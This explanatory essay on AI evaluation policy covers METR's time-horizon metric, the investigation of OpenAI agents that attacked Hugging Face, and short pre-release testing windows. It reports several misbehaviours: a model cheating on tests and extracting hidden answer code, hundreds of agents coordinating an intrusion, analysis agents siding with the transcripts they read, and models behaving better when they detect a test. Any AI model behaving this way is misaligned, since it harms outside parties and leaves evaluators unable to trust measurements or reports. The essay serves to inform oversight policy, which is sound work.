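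The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell these models, helped fund the trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on its advisory board. The funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main test before the work began. These precautions make it hard to see how the money could have produced the headline result.

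### METR's time horizon and the numbers people quote

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns readers against a natural misunderstanding of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and not how long the model can run.

To find this length, METR gives a model many tasks whose human completion times it has measured or estimated. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. One way to write the curve is

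chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person would need, *h* is the horizon and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

An invented example shows how sensitive the horizon can be to a few scoring judgements. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and one of five 16-hour tasks. The curve that fits these results has a horizon of four hours. If the testers then review two of the failures on the 16-hour tasks and count them as successes, the model has completed three of the five, and the horizon rises to about 50 hours, three times as long as any task in the test.

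Something similar happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. It exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the task had ruled out, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
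|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None stated |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

Each way of treating the cheating measures something slightly different, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly. METR says that none of the three numbers is a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to bathroom scales that read 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots. Yet Transformer also places the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, a ranking that relies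 on the measurement it has called into question.

METR still had to reach a conclusion. It judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. This judgement may well be right, but the evidence came partly from the company under assessment and partly from an assumption that this model would not be far ahead of the others. That assumption would fail if the model were surprisingly capable.

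METR also found the model's misbehaviour partly reassuring, because the cheating was so obvious that METR infers OpenAI would probably notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR says it might become more worried, since they may have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it means that no test result would settle the matter for a developer. METR accepts this and says that checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

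Policy texts tend to quote an estimate without its uncertainty or the methods behind it. The *International AI Safety Report* qualifies its half-hour figure for programming tasks with the words "reliably" and "some", but a minister who reads that figure does not learn how wide the interval around it is, how many tasks were used or how cheating was handled.

The minister may also be puzzled that METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from late 2025, a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes). This is probably because "reliably" means succeeding much more than half the time. In the invented example above, the original model had a horizon of four hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%. Both numbers are correct, so a law that mentioned "the time horizon" would have to specify the success rate to be useful.

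In a policy text, these measurements are probably most defensible as evidence of the direction and rough speed of change across many models, where one bad measurement matters less. A rule imposing duties on models above a 100-hour horizon would have been impossible to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, and would have given OpenAI a strong interest in how METR scores cheating.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could wait for a long study, because OpenAI was still training and using similar models and the public wanted to know what had happened. According to The Decoder, METR had written that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. METR and Redwood's investigation took six days on site.

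Mother Jones notes that the visit was supposed to last only two. METR's three investigators arrived on 29 July, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August to see more data. METR says each return visit substantially changed the report. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a set of 1,196, chosen to include nearly all the agents that had used the main message board.

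They had also misread a recurring term in the agents' messages as a project stage, and learned on the last visit that it was an agent's name. If they had stopped after two days, as planned, they would have published that mistake.

Scope and access limited the investigation, as well as time. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They estimate that they saw slightly over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board.

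The most unusual limit was that people did not read most of the evidence. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Even if each were only a million tokens long, one person working full-time at a normal reading speed would need more than 30 years to read them all. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of output.

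METR says these agents made errors that a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

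The agents that analysed the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it might have made the attackers' reasoning look better than it was. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out and was not confident that it would have caught a lie. Repeating part of the analysis with a different developer's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to let its transcripts go to a competitor's servers.

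How far we should rely on the report depends on what we want to decide. The finding that hundreds of supposedly separate agents had worked together is based on tens of thousands of messages, so a few misread transcripts would not overturn it. This evidence is enough to justify isolating agents better during tests. The report is far less useful for deciding whether OpenAI's next model will behave in the same way, because the investigation did not cover the causes. The reliability of its descriptions of what individual agents were thinking is in between, because the investigators chose them with help from an unreliable reader.

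METR published all these limitations at length, and its report is impressively frank for one published less than a month after the first visit. It seems a good example of serviceable truth. The danger is that people will cite it as the definitive account because no other outsiders have had the same access.

### Four days to test a model

Evaluators have even less time in the ordinary case, when a developer is about to release a model. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model, reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, and then received four. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release and that he expects the problem to get worse.

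Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power. The companies decide when to release a model, and an evaluator that asks for a month to test it may get no time at all. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

More testing time would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the test setting. Models also increasingly detect tests and may behave better during them, so 20 days of testing might only produce more examples of good behaviour.

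Short tests especially weaken the conclusion that a model does not give dangerous help, because testers who find nothing may just have run out of time. If they do find dangerous help within four days and check the result, the finding is nearly as strong as it would have been after a month.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden ability that will cause harm unless the developer adds a safeguard. If the ability exists, testers have a 10% chance of discovering it on each day they work. After four days without a discovery, the probability that the model has the ability is still 14%. After 20 days, it is 3%.

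The safeguard that costs 1 and halves a harm of 20 is worth having if the chance of that harm is above 10%. The developer should still use it after four days of testing that find nothing dangerous, but can reasonably leave it out after 20 such days. The same finding, "we found no dangerous capability", would therefore support opposite decisions depending on how long the testers had.

A developer that cannot wait 20 days for the evaluators to finish can reasonably release the model with the stricter safeguard in place, rather than treat the four-day result as a pass. The evaluators can continue for the remaining 16 days, and the developer can relax the safeguard if they still find nothing. This would inconvenience some customers for a few weeks. It would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer could not later add a safeguard to copies people already had.
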